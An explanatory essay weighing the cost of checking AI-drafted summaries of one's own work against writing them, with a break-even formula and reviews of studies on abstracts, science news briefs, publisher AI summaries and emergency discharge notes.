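# Is checking an AI summary of your own work cheaper than writing it?

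## What does checking an AI draft cost, and when is it cheaper than writing?

An abstract is the short summary at the start of a research paper, and authors normally write their own. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft one from the full text in seconds. An author who uses the draft has to check that it is right instead of writing one.

Publishers have already pushed authors towards checking AI summaries of their own work, sometimes without asking them. In December 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, added AI-written summaries to the article pages of its digital library and displayed them ahead of the authors' abstracts. *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* (Nelson, 2026) recounts that authors complained and the society soon put their abstracts first again. Nelson, who sits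 on the library's board, had suggested letting authors edit the summaries.

A researcher who accepts that offer first spends a little time writing the prompt and waiting for the draft. The checking cost is the time and effort of reading the draft, comparing it with the paper and deciding whether it is right. Correcting any problems the check finds is a separate repair cost. A material error is a mistake or omission that would mislead a reader or change a decision. If the check misses one, it becomes a residual error, and the last cost is the harm it does after the author has stopped working.

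Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student in Australia, faced only the last of these costs. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) reports that she found an AI-written question-and-answer section below the abstract of her paper on radioactive particles left by British atomic tests, some months after it was published. The section put the number of measurements behind the study at three instead of 51. Williams-Hoffman said she would throw out any paper in her field that had analysed only three samples. The publisher, Elsevier, had not told her about the section, and getting it corrected took several weeks and many messages.

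### Is judging easier than producing?

The appeal of AI drafts rests on an old belief that judging work takes less effort than producing it. A research strategy in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also depends on this belief. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described the strategy in 2022 in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. AI systems would produce alignment research and people would concentrate on evaluating it, since "evaluation is easier than generation". Most of Leike's support comes from everyday examples, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play and buyers who compare phones they could not build.

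NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, once had separate committees review the same papers, and they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. The agreement is decent evidence that a few hours of reading yield a useful verdict on a paper as a whole, but much weaker evidence that reviewers catch errors. Two committees can accept the same paper and overlook the same wrong number. They would also agree fairly often by chance, because the conference rejects most submissions. An author checking a draft abstract has a different task, which is to find the particular sentence that is wrong.

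Leike also appeals to theoretical computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In Sudoku, for example, filling the grid takes a lot of trial and error, while checking a full grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that checking is easier than solving for some problems.

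The analogy with the P ≠ NP conjecture is weaker than it seems. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture compares checking with solving only where checking is already easy. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Judging an abstract is also not a formal problem, because there is no rule for deciding whether it gives a fair account of the paper.

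Leike grants that checking is sometimes harder than producing. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. If a reviewer suspects a hidden flaw in code but isn't allowed to run it, rewriting the code could be easier than finding the flaw. By January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike was more hopeful about alignment overall but reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success. Judging whether a summary emphasizes the right things looks like a small task of this kind.

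John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the belief as a general rule. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he gives examples from his house, including a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator. He argues that deep research into any of them will usually reveal a flaw that makes the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers didn't know to look for the flaw, so it didn't affect the sale and the maker had no reason to remove it. Wentworth expects people who delegate work to AI to have the same problem.

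Wentworth gives no count of defective refrigerators, and concedes that testing the claim would take a lot of resources. Some commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that a buyer with limited time wants a good purchase, and can make one without finding every possible improvement. Another distinguished between outputs that leave the reviewer unsure, which the reviewer can send back, and the dangerous ones, which are wrong even though the reviewer feels sure about them. This distinction applies well to summaries such as abstracts, where omissions seem more likely than fabrications to be the dangerous kind of error. The author may notice a fabrication (a statement that the source does not support) because it is on the page, but has to remember a missing caveat unprompted.

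Checking an answer takes less work than producing it for some tasks, but not for others. Wei gives examples across this range in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing the essay.

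A checker can choose to verify only some of the statements, but then finding no errors means less. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model this for AI-written summaries and find that, with a fixed amount of checking, a pass gives less assurance about the whole summary as the number of claims grows. For example, if exactly one claim is wrong and the checker verifies three at random, the checker misses the error 70% of the time in a summary of ten claims and 90% of the time in a summary of thirty. A two-hundred-word abstract is short enough to check in full.

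### The verification-value paradox

Lawyers have debated a similar question about their own work. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that as AI makes legal work more efficient, the need to verify its output by hand grows correspondingly, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. AI tools cannot tell whether a statement is true and do not show how they arrived at it, but lawyers are responsible for everything they submit to the court. Yuvaraj concludes that lawyers must verify all of it, and that this duty is greatest where the stakes are highest.

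Yuvaraj rightly calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a commentary for general readers. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that no study of working time supports it. The reply adds that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and partners' drafts, and that people misstate judgments too. A lawyer with more than thirty years in practice responded in the comments that invented cases are a different kind of burden, because someone searching for a judgment that does not exist will never find it.

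The practitioner is right to raise human error. A comparison of the time saved with the time spent verifying should also count the mistakes the expert would have made alone and the mistakes that get past the check.

### The break-even condition

Measure everything in minutes. G is the time it takes to obtain the draft, C the checking cost and F the repair cost when there is something to repair. W is the time it takes to write the text unaided. The chance that the draft contains a material error is q, and d is the catch rate, the share of such errors that the checker notices. The expert's own text contains a material error with chance h. L is the loss from one residual error, put in minutes by asking how much work it would be worth doing to avoid it. The expected costs are then:

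AI route: G + C + q·d·F + q(1 − d)·L

Writing: W + h·L

The product q·d is the chance that the draft has an error and the checker catches it, which brings on a repair. The product q(1 − d) is the chance that the error gets through. When the AI route saves time but lets more errors through, the two routes cost the same at

L* = (W − G − C − q·d·F) / (q(1 − d) − h)

which is the number of minutes saved divided by the added chance of a residual error. Below L* the AI route is cheaper. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works with the same ratio under the name "break-even defect cost". If the AI route saves time and lets through no more errors than the expert would make alone, it wins whatever an error costs.

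As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose G = 2, C = 15, q = 0.3, d = 0.5, F = 10, W = 60 and h = 0.05. The AI route takes 2 + 15 + 1.5 = 18.5 minutes plus an expected loss of 0.15·L, and writing takes 60 minutes plus 0.05·L. The author saves 41.5 minutes but accepts an extra 0.10 chance of a residual error, so the break-even loss is 415 minutes, or just under seven hours. The loss from a clumsy phrase in an internal memo is far smaller than that, but the loss from a wrong sample size in a published abstract may well be larger.

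Suppose that an error left in the finished summary wastes 600 minutes. Counting that lost time, the AI route takes 108.5 minutes on average and writing takes 90. An author who uses AI therefore spends 41.5 fewer minutes producing the summary but is 18.5 minutes worse off overall. The author is unlikely to notice, because the saving comes every time, while the loss comes in 15 cases out of 100, often much later, and sometimes falls on someone else.

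The same invented numbers, with a few changes, show which terms matter most:

| Route | Working minutes | Chance of residual error | Break-even loss (minutes) | Total cost if L = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing unaided | 60 | 0.05 | – | 90 |
| AI draft, as above | 18.5 | 0.15 | 415 | 108.5 |
| AI draft, hurried check (C = 7.5, d = 0.3) | 10.4 | 0.21 | 310 | 136.4 |
| AI draft, careful check (C = 30, d = 0.8) | 34.4 | 0.06 | 2,560 | 70.4 |
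| AI draft with fewer errors (q = 0.05) | 17.25 | 0.025 | none: AI route always wins | 32.25 |

Among the three checks of the same draft, the slower ones have lower total costs, mainly because they catch more errors. If a check caught five errors in six, the remaining risk would fall to 0.05, the same as when the expert writes the summary, and the loss would no longer affect the comparison.

The draft's error rate matters just as much, and 0.3 is far too high for some tasks. In Lijo's 2026 experiment, a small Claude model drafted 140 briefs of figures from company filings without an error, so its error rate on that task is below about 2% with 95% confidence. The result does not transfer directly to abstracts, because omissions and wrong emphasis are more likely when summarising an argument than when copying figures.

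Lijo also calculates a break-even point for a real experiment, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task chosen because the AI model GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 0.245 rise in the error rate gives about 47 minutes saved per additional wrong answer. Using the AI therefore saved time overall only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that, and Lijo doubts that many clients would accept those terms.

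For simplicity, the condition assumes that a draft has at most one material error and that every repair works, and it ignores the possibility that a checker wrongly changes a correct sentence. It also treats d as fixed, although longer checking should raise it. How long to check is a separate choice, and a pressing one where a few people review many AI agents.

The costs of using an AI draft may fall on different people. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this formally. A worker can do a task, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. The worker chooses by weighing personal effort against a personal share of the gains and losses, while the institution has its own stakes. In the model, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing,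 and a tiny difference in skill at catching errors can tip a worker from one to the other. Some workers then gain from AI while their institution loses, even though nobody in the model is careless or misinformed. Similarly, an author can save forty minutes by using an AI abstract that misleads its readers.

### Time, edits, effort and errors

Studies of AI drafting measure different parts of this account. Timing the work measures G, C and the repairs together, but not the residual errors. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes to write without AI. One checks it against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, accepts it and finishes in six. Judged on time alone, the second analyst did better, but that brief still contains both wrong figures.

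Edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, is easier to collect than time because it needs only the draft and the final version. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, tested how closely it tracks editing time. Four accounting experts each corrected the same 200 AI-written answers about accounting, which gave 800 timed edits. The correlation between edit distance and time was 0.68, or 0.59 when the calculation allowed for text that the experts could have pasted in from a reference answer. Squaring these correlations shows that edit distance accounts for about a third to a half of the variation in time. In a separate set of translations corrected by five professionals, edit distance correlated at 0.82 to 0.91 with keystrokes but only 0.55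 to 0.73 with time, which is roughly what one would expect if much of the work is reading and thinking.

Edit distance is even less informative about accuracy. *MindCopilot* (2026) criticizes it for counting a factual correction the same as a trivial character change. Changing "three" to "51" in the text about Williams-Hoffman's paper takes five character edits, fewer than many stylistic changes. An edit distance of zero can mean either that the draft was perfect or that the author never read it.

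Working from an AI draft can feel easier without taking less time. In *From bench to bot*, Requarth describes two studies that timed clinicians as they answered patients' messages. Those who started from AI drafts took about as long as those who did not, but in one of the studies they reported less mental load, which is worthwhile even if it saves no time. People can also misjudge how long they take. Lijo notes that in a study by the research organisation METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI and misjudged its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

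None of these measures gives the catch rate. Calculating it requires knowing which errors were in the draft, either because experimenters planted them or because an independent expert checked the text afterwards.

### Checking one's own work and checking another's

The terms of the condition also depend on who does the checking. An outsider has to read the paper before either writing an abstract or properly checking one, so the reading adds equally to W and C and cancels out, unless the outsider skips it when checking an AI draft, as people are tempted to do when a draft is fluent. An author has already done the reading. Wei observes that checking becomes trivial for someone who has the answer key, and authors have something close to one for their own results. But knowing the paper also makes writing faster, so W shrinks along with C and the author has less time to save.

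Nelson also suggests that authors judge AI summaries of their own papers more harshly than AI summaries of other people's. Nelson likens this to the "Gell-Mann amnesia effect", Michael Crichton's name for spotting a newspaper's mistakes on a subject one knows and then trusting the same paper on everything else. The evidence is a set of social media complaints, which Nelson calls anecdotal. Stricter authors also don't necessarily catch more errors. Nelson says that authors who know a machine wrote the text will criticize its phrasing and structure even where they find no substantive error. Fixing those faults lengthens the editing and raises the edit distance without removing any material errors.

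Results from one kind of checker may therefore not apply to another. Devatine and Abraham timed accounting experts as they corrected a machine's answers to other people's questions, with a reference answer beside them. An author checking an abstract has the paper and remembers writing it.

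## What happens when researchers edit AI versions of abstracts, including their own?

One small experiment comes close to having authors check AI summaries of their own work. In *Will ChatGPT-4 improve the quality of medical abstracts?* (2024), Gravel, Dion and colleagues recruited 24 researchers who were about to submit abstracts to a conference on child health. Each sent in an abstract they considered finished. The investigators gave it to GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, along with the conference's rules on length and structure, and asked it to make the abstract clearer. They returned the AI version within a day. The researcher then wrote a final version, using as much or as little of the AI version as they liked, and scored all three versions from 0 to 100.

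On average, the researchers rated their original abstracts 82, the AI versions 65 and their final versions 90. Eighteen of the 24 would not have been comfortable submitting the AI version unedited, but eighteen said ChatGPT had improved their final abstract, so at least twelve must have said both.

The researchers also reported ten minor and three major factual errors in the AI versions. An error counted as minor if it left the abstract's conclusion intact or barely affected its chance of acceptance. For example, many AI versions dropped the confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is. The major errors included leaving out the primary outcome (the main thing a study sets out to measure) and muddling or dropping results. These major errors are roughly what the break-even condition treats as material, and they affected at most three of the 24 abstracts.

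That count probably understates how much was missing. The researchers who would not submit the AI version mostly objected that it left out important information, yet at least 15 of those 18 had reported no major factual error. Perhaps they didn't think of a missing fact as a factual error, or perhaps they wanted much more from an abstract than the absence of major errors. Either way, someone had to put the information back, which takes work. GPT-4's task was also easier in one respect than drafting an abstract from a whole paper, where there is far more to leave out. It was rewriting a finished abstract, so everything it dropped was in the text it had just received.

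The experiment doesn't show what share of the AI's errors the authors caught, because nobody else checked the AI versions. The authors noticed thirteen errors, but there may have been more. An independent reader could have counted them with fairly little effort by comparing each AI version with the author's original. Nobody checked the final versions for remaining AI errors either, so that number is also unknown.

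Three of the investigators scored the original and final versions without knowing which was which. Their scores rose by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 8 points when the authors scored their own abstracts, and in 10 of 72 comparisons they scored the final version lower. Gravel and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the abstracts improved. It does confirm that, but the gain is only about a seventh of what the authors reported. The blind figure is safer because the authors knew which version was their latest, and the investigators had expected from the start that nobody would score their own final version below their original. Still, the authors might also have seen real improvements that an outsider would miss.

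Even the 1.1 points may not be due to the AI. The experiment had no comparison group of researchers who simply reread their abstracts a day later, and Gravel and colleagues acknowledge that a second look might have helped on its own.

Nobody recorded time, and there was little to save because the researchers had already written their abstracts before GPT-4 saw them. Reading the AI version and choosing from it was extra work. The experiment is best seen as testing whether AI is worth consulting as another reviewer. By the researchers' own scores, the gain was 11 points for those only moderately comfortable in English and 5 for those very comfortable. With eight people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. It would make sense, though, since people who write slowly in English have more to gain from a machine's phrasing.

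### Writers judging summaries of papers they had already covered

In December 2023, the press team of the journal *Science* and its sister journals began a longer trial, with checkers who knew the papers well but had not written them. Each week, the team sends reporters news briefs of 250 to 350 words about new research. Eisenstadt (2025) reported in *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* that ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, did not meet the team's standards.

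Eisenstadt, a senior writer on the team, led the trial and described it to Fogarty in the podcast interview *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. Each week for about a year, the writers nominated papers they had already summarised, around 64 in all. ChatGPT summarised each paper in response to three prompts. One asked for a plain summary for lay readers, another for a more precise summary at a high-school reading level, and the third set out the team's own template. The writer who had covered the paper then scored the summaries from one to five on how compelling they were and whether they could run in the press package.

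The average scores were all between two and three. According to *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, only one summary received a five on either question, and the writers gave a one 30 times. They complained that ChatGPT overhyped findings, left out context and confused correlation with causation. One writer thought a summary was so inaccurate that Eisenstadt must have uploaded the wrong paper.

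The writers knew which summary came from the machine and had their own beside it. The interviewer in *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*, on the science writers' blog The Last Word on Nothing, asked whether an independent judge would have been fairer. Eisenstadt answered that the writers were too busy for a blind design, and that only someone who knew the study would notice if a summary failed to mention the sample size or that the subjects were mice. The second reason is a good one, because an outsider without the paper can't see an omission. But the design left the judging to people who were comparing a machine's work with their own, at a time when many writers were wondering whether such machines would replace them.

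The writers probably also lowered the scores by picking some papers because they were full of jargon, controversial or sensitive, and by never showing ChatGPT a finished brief. A low score could mean that a summary was wrong or only that it was in the wrong style, so the scores can't be turned into an error rate.

A paper in *Science Advances* had found a correlation between higher body mass index in children and developing schizophrenia, but one of ChatGPT's suggested titles, "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds", presented the link as causal. The title is short, clear and plausible, so the mistake is easy to miss. Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that an editor who had not read the paper might not spot it, and would have to read the whole study, including the methods, to be sure. That would make the work harder than before.

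The writers in the trial had already done that reading, so checking should have taken them about as little effort as it would take anyone but the author. But Eisenstadt told Fogarty that the summaries needed too much editing to be worth the bother. ChatGPT did better on review articles, in which a person has already interpreted the research, but Eisenstadt doubted that even those summaries would be worth fact-checking.

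This is an expert's untested estimate of whether starting from an AI draft saves work. The team did not time the writing of a brief, and nobody edited an AI summary to publishable quality to see how long it took. The estimate is believable for this team. Its writers produce briefs every week and are presumably fast, so a draft can save them little time. They also have a lot to lose if an error remains. Eisenstadt said that a reporter's trust takes a long time to rebuild, and that using AI seemed like more work given the chance of missing a mistake. A researcher who writes two abstracts a year and shows them to a co-author first could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

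The scores are out of date. The trial ended at about the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The team also kept its prompts nearly fixed, and its only change was to add a successful request to stop writing "groundbreaking".

### Editors change AI abstracts less

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, ran a much larger experiment, with 297 editors and 891 edited abstracts. The editors were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and none worked on their own papers. They had to have a background in computer science. About 80% were students, and just over half had a degree with a major or minor in computer science.

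The abstracts came from 45 papers presented at eight leading computer-science conferences in 2024. For each paper, GPT-4o extracted the passages needed to write an abstract, and the investigators checked these excerpts by hand. GPT-4o then wrote an abstract from them. Each editor worked on three papers, with the excerpts shown beside the abstract to be edited. Some editors got the AI abstracts and others got the published ones. Only half of each group knew whether a person or AI had written them.

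Editors earned $15 for taking part and another $15 if at least two of three reviewers voted to accept one of their three abstracts, picked at random. Small bonuses for good predictions brought the maximum to $31.50. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, saw each edited abstract next to the published one and rated how well it did justice to the research on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant that the two were equally good. Any rating above 50 counted as a vote to accept.

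| Abstract the editor received | Did the editor know the source? | Number edited | Mean edit distance (characters) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | No | 225 | 245 | 70.6% |
| Published, human-written | No | 225 | 310 | 73.0% |
| AI-written | Yes | 222 | 211 | 77.3% |
| Published, human-written | Yes | 219 | 248 | 73.6% |

Editors who did not know the source changed about 65 fewer characters in AI abstracts than in human-written ones. If the source made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Editors changed 62 fewer characters in human-written abstracts when they knew the source, a difference that would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. The other differences in edit distance could easily be due to chance, as could most of the differences in acceptance. The closest to an exception is the rise in acceptance of AI abstracts from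 70.6% to 77.3% when editors knew the source, which would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Even the clearer results are slightly less certain than they look. The test for the human-written abstracts treats all 444 as independent, although each editor supplied three of them and editors differed a lot in how much they tended to change. Hazra and colleagues also write in their conclusion that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when editors knew the source, but their own averages show less editing in that case, 211 characters against 245.

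The shorter edit distances for AI abstracts may not mean that those abstracts needed less work to become acceptable. The human-written abstracts had already appeared at leading conferences, yet editors changed more in them than in the AI abstracts. Editors who did not know the source changed an average of 310 characters in the human-written abstracts, or about two sentences' worth. They were probably changing things because they were being paid to improve an abstract, rather than mainly correcting mistakes. The changes were not always improvements either. By the investigators' measures of style, these editors tended to make the human-written abstracts heavier and slightly less cohesive.

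The scoring rule added to the problem by giving editors of published abstracts more reason to make changes than editors of AI abstracts. If an editor left a published abstract alone, reviewers would see two identical texts, and rating them as equal counted as a vote to reject. An unedited AI abstract could still beat the published one because it was already different.

A low edit distance for an AI abstract could mean that the draft was good or that the editor checked it poorly. The experiment did not count the errors in the AI abstracts before and after editing, so we cannot tell which. The reviewers judged how well an abstract represented the research, which is different from looking for false statements. Nobody's pay depended directly on accuracy.

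The amount of editing is also only a rough guide to the time it takes, as Devatine and Abraham's timings showed. The whole session, including the excerpts and all the questionnaires, took 68 minutes on average, or at most about 23 minutes per abstract. The editing software timed every keystroke, but the main analysis compares characters, not minutes. Even keystroke times would miss the time an editor spends reading.

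Hazra and colleagues found that more heavily edited abstracts were more likely to be accepted, and they suggest this helps explain why more AI abstracts were accepted when editors knew the source. But editors who knew the source made fewer changes on average, so by this reasoning their abstracts should have been accepted less often. The increase may be due to chance, or those editors may have made better changes.

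Editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human-written ones, while those with bachelor's or master's degrees changed the AI abstracts less. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the oddities of AI prose and that others mistake its fluency for quality. They may be right, but the result would fit equally well if experienced writers had stronger tastes. A paper's author is usually more like the editors with doctorates, and so would probably edit an AI abstract more than the averages suggest. The experiment can't show whether the extra editing would remove any material errors.

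### Readable drafts and confident editors

Among editors who did not know the source of their abstracts, those given AI versions were more confident that their edited versions would be accepted, by 2.3 points on a scale that went up to 50. This is the most worrying result in the experiment. These editors also found their abstracts more readable, rating them 73 out of 100, while those given human-written abstracts rated theirs 68. Each extra point of readability went with 0.22 points of confidence, so the five-point gap in readability accounts for about 1.1 of the 2.3 points. The remaining 1.2 points are few enough to be due to chance.

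The extra confidence did not lead to more acceptances. Reviewers accepted 70.6% of these AI abstracts and 73.0% of the human-written ones. Editors also changed less in the abstracts they found more readable. Smooth prose seems to make an editor feel that the work is nearly done, whether or not it is. This would be a serious weakness in a checker, because a sentence can be smooth and wrong, like ChatGPT's title about obesity and schizophrenia.

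However, the evidence that readability leads to confidence is only a correlation. The investigators randomly assigned the source of the abstracts, but they did not control how readable each editor found them. Each editor gave both ratings after finishing the edits, so an editor who was pleased with the result may have rated both higher. A better test would give editors smooth and clumsy versions of the same facts, plant a few errors in both, and compare how often editors caught them.

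What the six interviewed editors said about checking AI text also differed from what the larger group did. One compared AI to an employee whose work has to be rechecked until they prove themselves, and another said they always double-check because language models make things up. Yet in the experiment, editors who knew that an abstract was AI-written did not change it more than editors who did not know. Those willing to use AI for their own writing changed it noticeably less. Pangram, an AI-text detector, still classed about four in five of the edited AI abstracts as AI-written.

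The light editing looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. But it was the right response if GPT-4o's drafts were accurate, and nobody can judge that without knowing what errors, if any, the abstracts contained.

### Readers who can't check

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied 69 people who read abstracts without the papers. The readers had a background in machine learning, and most had or were working towards a doctorate. Each saw three abstracts for each of three papers: the original, one that a language model wrote from the full paper, and the model's rewrite of the original. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on ordinary hardware and much weaker than the models most researchers would use for this.

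About half of the readers had to guess where each abstract came from. They were right 35 times out of 98 (36%), while random guessing would give 33%. Of the 33 abstracts the model wrote from scratch, they recognised three and credited 20 to a human author. One reader praised an AI abstract as the work of a well-educated researcher with a clear understanding of the problem.

When readers chose their favourite of the three abstracts, 45% picked the rewritten one, and 27% to 28% picked each of the others. The preference came mainly from readers who knew which was which, 55% of whom chose the rewritten one. Those who had to guess had no clear favourite. So readers may have partly liked the idea of a human author with AI help.

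These ratings measure how trustworthy an abstract sounds. Readers who have only the title and abstract can't tell whether the sample size is right or whether a limitation has been left out. Nelson, a computer scientist, had a similar problem with the preprint server bioRxiv, which offers AI summaries at different reading levels. For a paper about proteins, Nelson found the 88-word general summary easier to follow than the 219-word abstract, but could only guess whether the summary was any good.

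Akpinar's readers and Gravel's researchers both judged authors' abstracts that a language model had rewritten. The readers liked the rewritten abstracts at least as much as the originals, even though a weak model had produced them, but the researchers, who were judging rewrites of their own abstracts, scored them 17 points lower. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, prompts and fields, but the direction of the gap fits Nelson's suggestion that authors are harsher about their own work.

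Nelson attributes the researchers' reaction partly to pride. They don't mind a machine extracting keywords or parsing citations, because they think computers are for that, but they see writing abstracts as their own job. Nelson compares their reaction to the uncanny valley, the idea that an almost human face is more disturbing than a cartoon. The other explanation is that authors know what the rewritten version has lost. Gravel's study supports this at least partly, since most of the researchers who would not submit the AI version complained about missing information, not its tone.

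A simple experiment could separate the two. Outsiders would compare the author's version with the AI version, some with access to the paper and some without. If the outsiders with the paper were as critical as the authors, the authors' complaints would be about content. Suitable pairs of abstracts are not hard to collect. bidt's *Scientific writing with AI* describes a study by a German research institute in which doctoral students supplied 18 of their own abstracts, each in two versions, one written with ChatGPT's help and one without. Another 23 researchers made 79 comparisons between them, but they chose the version they preferred, so this study didn't measure accuracy either.

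### When the author finds the error after publication

When a publisher posts an AI summary without asking the author, the author may be the first reader who can tell that it is wrong. Williams-Hoffman, whose paper rested on 51 measurements, not three, quickly saw the problem. Times Higher Education reports that the AI had apparently confused her method with that of an earlier study she cited. An outsider could have been fooled even while checking, because a search of the paper for the number three might have found it in a passage about other people's work.

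Elsevier described the question-and-answer section as part of a short test with human oversight. It had labelled the text as AI-generated, linked to the sources, and encouraged users to verify the content themselves. Leaving this check to readers is inefficient. The author could have checked the section once, in a few minutes, from memory. Each reader who took Elsevier's advice would have had to open the paper and work through the methods, which most people reading an abstract presumably don't want to do yet.

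How hard an error is to fix also depends on who controls the text. A correction that takes seconds in one's own draft took Williams-Hoffman weeks, and Elsevier later deleted the whole section without telling her. A colleague of hers who studies bushfires found similar mistakes in an AI summary of one of his papers and wrote to the journal, which never replied. He said the summary was wrong the entire time it was online.

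The Association for Computing Machinery's summaries drew similar complaints. In December 2025, a Mastodon user named wilbowma urged authors to look up the AI summaries of their papers and report any mistakes. Wilbowma had checked several summaries and warned that every one contained subtle inaccuracies that could easily mislead even experts. The association had asked for such feedback and said it regularly audited the summaries for errors.

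Complaints like these prove that errors exist, but not how common they are. The post does not list the inaccuracies or give an exact number of summaries, and an author who finds nothing wrong has little reason to write about it. News organisations have had similar trouble, and their error rates are just as hard to estimate. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 articles from which Bloomberg had removed an AI summary after publication, but without the total number of summaries Bloomberg published, we can't tell whether the error rate was high or low.

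Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, instead asks authors to pay. Harrison Dupré reports in *The Publisher of the Journal "Nature" Is Emailing Authors of Scientific Papers* that it offers them AI-generated "Media Kits" that summarise and promote their own papers, for $49 each. The draft at least goes to someone who can check it with little effort, but the buyer has to pay for it and then check it. One researcher called the offer ridiculous.

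Nelson proposed to the association's board that authors be allowed to edit the summaries. Authors can check and correct them with the least effort, but this would work only for authors the publisher can reach. The association's main journal goes back to 1954, and Nelson points out that neither an opt-in nor an opt-out rule solves the problem of a large archive whose authors nobody can contact. Somebody else would have to read each of those papers before checking its summary.

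## Is editing an AI draft faster than writing one when the time is measured?

None of the experiments on abstracts timed authors while they checked a draft. Most of the good timing data comes from medicine. After seeing a patient, a clinician writes a note summarising the visit, so a clinician who corrects an AI draft of that note is checking a summary of their own work, much like an author checking an AI abstract. Hospital record software also logs when someone opens a note, types in it and signs it, so researchers can compare thousands of notes without timing anyone by hand.

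But clinical notes are more routine than abstracts, and clinicians, like *Science*'s press writers, get so much writing practice that a draft may save them little time.

### The same fifty patients, twice

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in Seoul each write discharge notes for 50 past patients in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, the physicians edited AI-drafted notes for the same patients, presented in a new random order. This produced 300 notes written from scratch and 300 edited drafts.

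The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0. The saving was larger when there was more to report. It was typically 24 seconds for patients the emergency physicians managed alone, 43 seconds when one specialist team was involved, and 48.5 seconds when several were.

The drafts came from a small open model that the investigators had trained on medical text and then on 592 of the hospital's discharge cases. The investigators also chose which parts of the record the model could read, leaving out the unreliable ones. A general chatbot with a short prompt might not do as well.

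Every physician wrote first and edited AI drafts second, so the time saved can't all be attributed to the AI. By the second session they had already worked out what to say about each patient, perhaps two hours earlier, and had practised on fifty notes. Shuffling the patients removes neither advantage, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Having half of the physicians start with the drafts would have controlled for both. Memory and practice alone are unlikely to have halved the time, but they could explain a fair part of the saving.

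The physicians had not treated these patients themselves. In the second session, though, they checked a summary of a case they had just summarised, much like an author who has written an abstract and then sees the AI's version.

Three senior physicians who had written none of the notes then rated all the versions from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which:

| | Written from scratch | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
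|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

At face value, the physicians' edits, which took half a minute per draft, made the drafts tidier but slightly less complete and correct. But the raters saw the same 50 drafts six times, once with each physician's notes, and may have come to recognise them. When Song and colleagues counted only the first time a rater saw each case, the unedited drafts no longer scored clearly higher than the edited ones. The raters also agreed least about correctness. It is safer to conclude that editing did not measurably improve accuracy.

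Average ratings can hide a rare but serious error, so the investigators also checked the 50 drafts for omissions and fabrications. They found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

Six drafts had omissions. Song and colleagues compared these with the 36 notes that the physicians had written from scratch for the same patients, and 21 of those notes lacked the same item. They infer that the missing details were unimportant. They may be right, but in the other 15 notes a physician working unaided had thought the detail worth including. The paper reports how many physicians caught the fabrication, but not how many restored the missing details when they edited the drafts.

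One draft in 50 contained a fabrication, and one physician in six missed it. At those rates, one edited note in 300 would still contain a fabrication. Editing saved 35 seconds per note, or just under three hours over 300 notes. If physicians never invent a procedure when they write unaided, editing saves time overall as long as correcting a fabricated procedure in the record takes less than that. This break-even estimate is rough, because a single fabrication is far too few for a reliable rate and the calculation leaves out omissions.

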